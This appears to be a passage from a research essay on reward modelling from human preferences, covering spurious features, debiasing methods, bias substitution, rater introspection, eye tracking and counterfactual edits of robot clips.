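With camera images as input and the colours swapped, an ordinary model trained on both tasks chose correctly in 16.7% of picking comparisons, so it was mostly following colour. The model with reasons chose correctly in 70.7%. With four tasks, the ordinary model scored 53.3% and the model with reasons scored 96.0%.

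The word "larger" alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The network that turns clips into numbers learns from the same comparisons, so it could represent redness along the direction for "larger". Giving the same reason for red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another works against this, because one rule has to fit both. The reasons were scripted and always true, which would be hard for a rater to match, but the method may not need many of them. In a version without images, reasons for a quarter of the comparisons gave 78.3% accuracy on swapped colours, compared with 54.0% for a model trained only on the rater's picks.

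Other methods act on the reward model itself:

- *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward to be statistically independent of features such as length. The paper acknowledges that this is necessary, but not sufficient, for a reward that would stay the same if only the length changed.
- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information inside the model. Its average reward for maths answers then barely varied with their length.
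- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activity tracks an unwanted feature and cancels their effect when the model compares two answers.
- *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a plainer style and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes, and whether the rejected answer overtakes it.

Removing one unwanted feature can make another more influential. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

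Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The tester has to train or select a policy with the corrected reward and measure what else changes. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. In the robot example, a model corrected so that it no longer penalises speed might start to penalise long strides instead.

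A more robust reward model is more likely to rely on the rater's real reasons. But its designers have to decide which features it should use, and they can't learn from the reward model which ones influenced the rater.

### Asking the rater

The obvious way to find out what moved raters is to ask them. They could mark the frames where a robot went wrong, underline the faulty sentence in an answer, or explain their choice in a few words. *PREDILECT* (2024) uses written comments. ChatGPT-4 interprets each comment, then a search finds the matching parts of the segment and highlights them as good or bad, and the reward model is trained with these highlights. For instance, if a rater complained that the robot came too close to a person, the search could pick out the steps where the two were closest.

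Marks like these contain information that a comparison lacks, but they depend on raters knowing their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason.

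*Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience* cites the objection that many readers took Nisbett and Wilson's work to refute introspection in general, although the two accepted that people can report their inner experience accurately. The objection is fair, but it gives limited support to raters' marks. A rater who says "I saw the robot stumble" is reporting an experience, but "I rejected the clip because it stumbled" is a claim about a cause, which is the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson doubted.

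More recent evidence partly supports even these claims about causes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

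So raters' reasons are worth collecting. But those participants chose in controlled settings, using attributes the experimenters had defined. A rater watching a robot for 1.5 seconds has to pick out the relevant events as well as weigh them, and may name the fall because it is easiest to describe.

Eye tracking doesn't depend on a verbal report. It records where a rater looks many times a second, so it could show whether the rater looked at the sharp turn at all. But where raters look doesn't always show what decided their choice. A fall attracts the eye because it is sudden, even if the rater has already made up their mind, and an awkward posture may hold a rater's gaze because it is hard to make out. A lack of progress can decide the choice even though there is no single moment to look at. The Atari eye-tracking study that Kim and colleagues cite has the same limitation. Eye tracking is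 probably most useful for ruling things out, since a detail the rater never looked at is unlikely to have decided the choice.

### Changing one moment and asking again

The most direct test is to change one moment of the clip and have people judge the new version. Suppose the robot turns sharply at step 20 and falls at step 40. To separate the effects of the turn and the fall on people's judgments, a researcher needs four clips that pair a sharp or gentle turn with a fall or no fall.

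A simulator can produce all four clips without breaking the laws of physics. If rerunning the clip with a gentle turn prevents the fall, a brief push just before step 40 can make the robot fall anyway. After a sharp turn, a small supporting force can keep it upright. These forces don't appear in the video, but they may leave traces in the movement, so the other two clips should include small pushes that don't change the outcome. The double rewrite of text uses the same idea. Ending the clip before the fall would be easier, but it would change the ending, which people may weigh heavily.

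Raters then compare each of the four clips with the same reference clip, which should be of middling quality so that the choices are not all one-sided. Each rater should see only one version of any clip. Showing the original beside the edited version would require fewer judgements, but it would draw attention to their one difference, which the rater might not otherwise have cared about.

Here is one possible set of results, with the log-odds of choosing the clip over the reference in brackets:

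| | Stays up | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle turn | 73% (1) | 12% (−2) |
| Sharp turn | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |

The sharp turn takes 1 point off the clip if the robot stays up and nothing if it falls. The fall takes off 3 points after a gentle turn and 2 after a sharp one. Shapley values would average these effects and give −0.5 to the turn and −2.5 to the fall. But the original clip has both events, and making only the turn gentle would not have changed anyone's judgment. One importance score per step can't show that the turn's effect depends on the fall, and neither can an experiment that edits only one moment.

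With 100 judgements of each version, the difference between the turn's two effects (1 and 0) would have a standard error of about 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 of each, the standard error would be about 0.27. That would take 1,600 judgements for one clip, or roughly two hours of work at the three to five seconds per judgement that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took. The result would be an average over raters. To learn about a single person, a researcher could make the same kind of edit to many clips and estimate how sensitive that person is to sharp turns in general.

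The reward model can score the same clips, and its score differences are also log-odds, so the two sets of effects can be compared directly. Suppose that slowing a robot from a run to a walk, with everything else unchanged, raises the model's score by 2 points but doesn't change the raters' choices. Then the model must be relying on something that merely accompanied the raters' real reason, even if its importance scores are faithful.

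No published study appears to have run this experiment with human raters. In the closest work on robots, Wang et al. had GPT-4o make the edits and judge the results. Reber et al. and He et al. gave their edited answers to the reward model rather than to people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences through targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately vary features of the answers that people judge.
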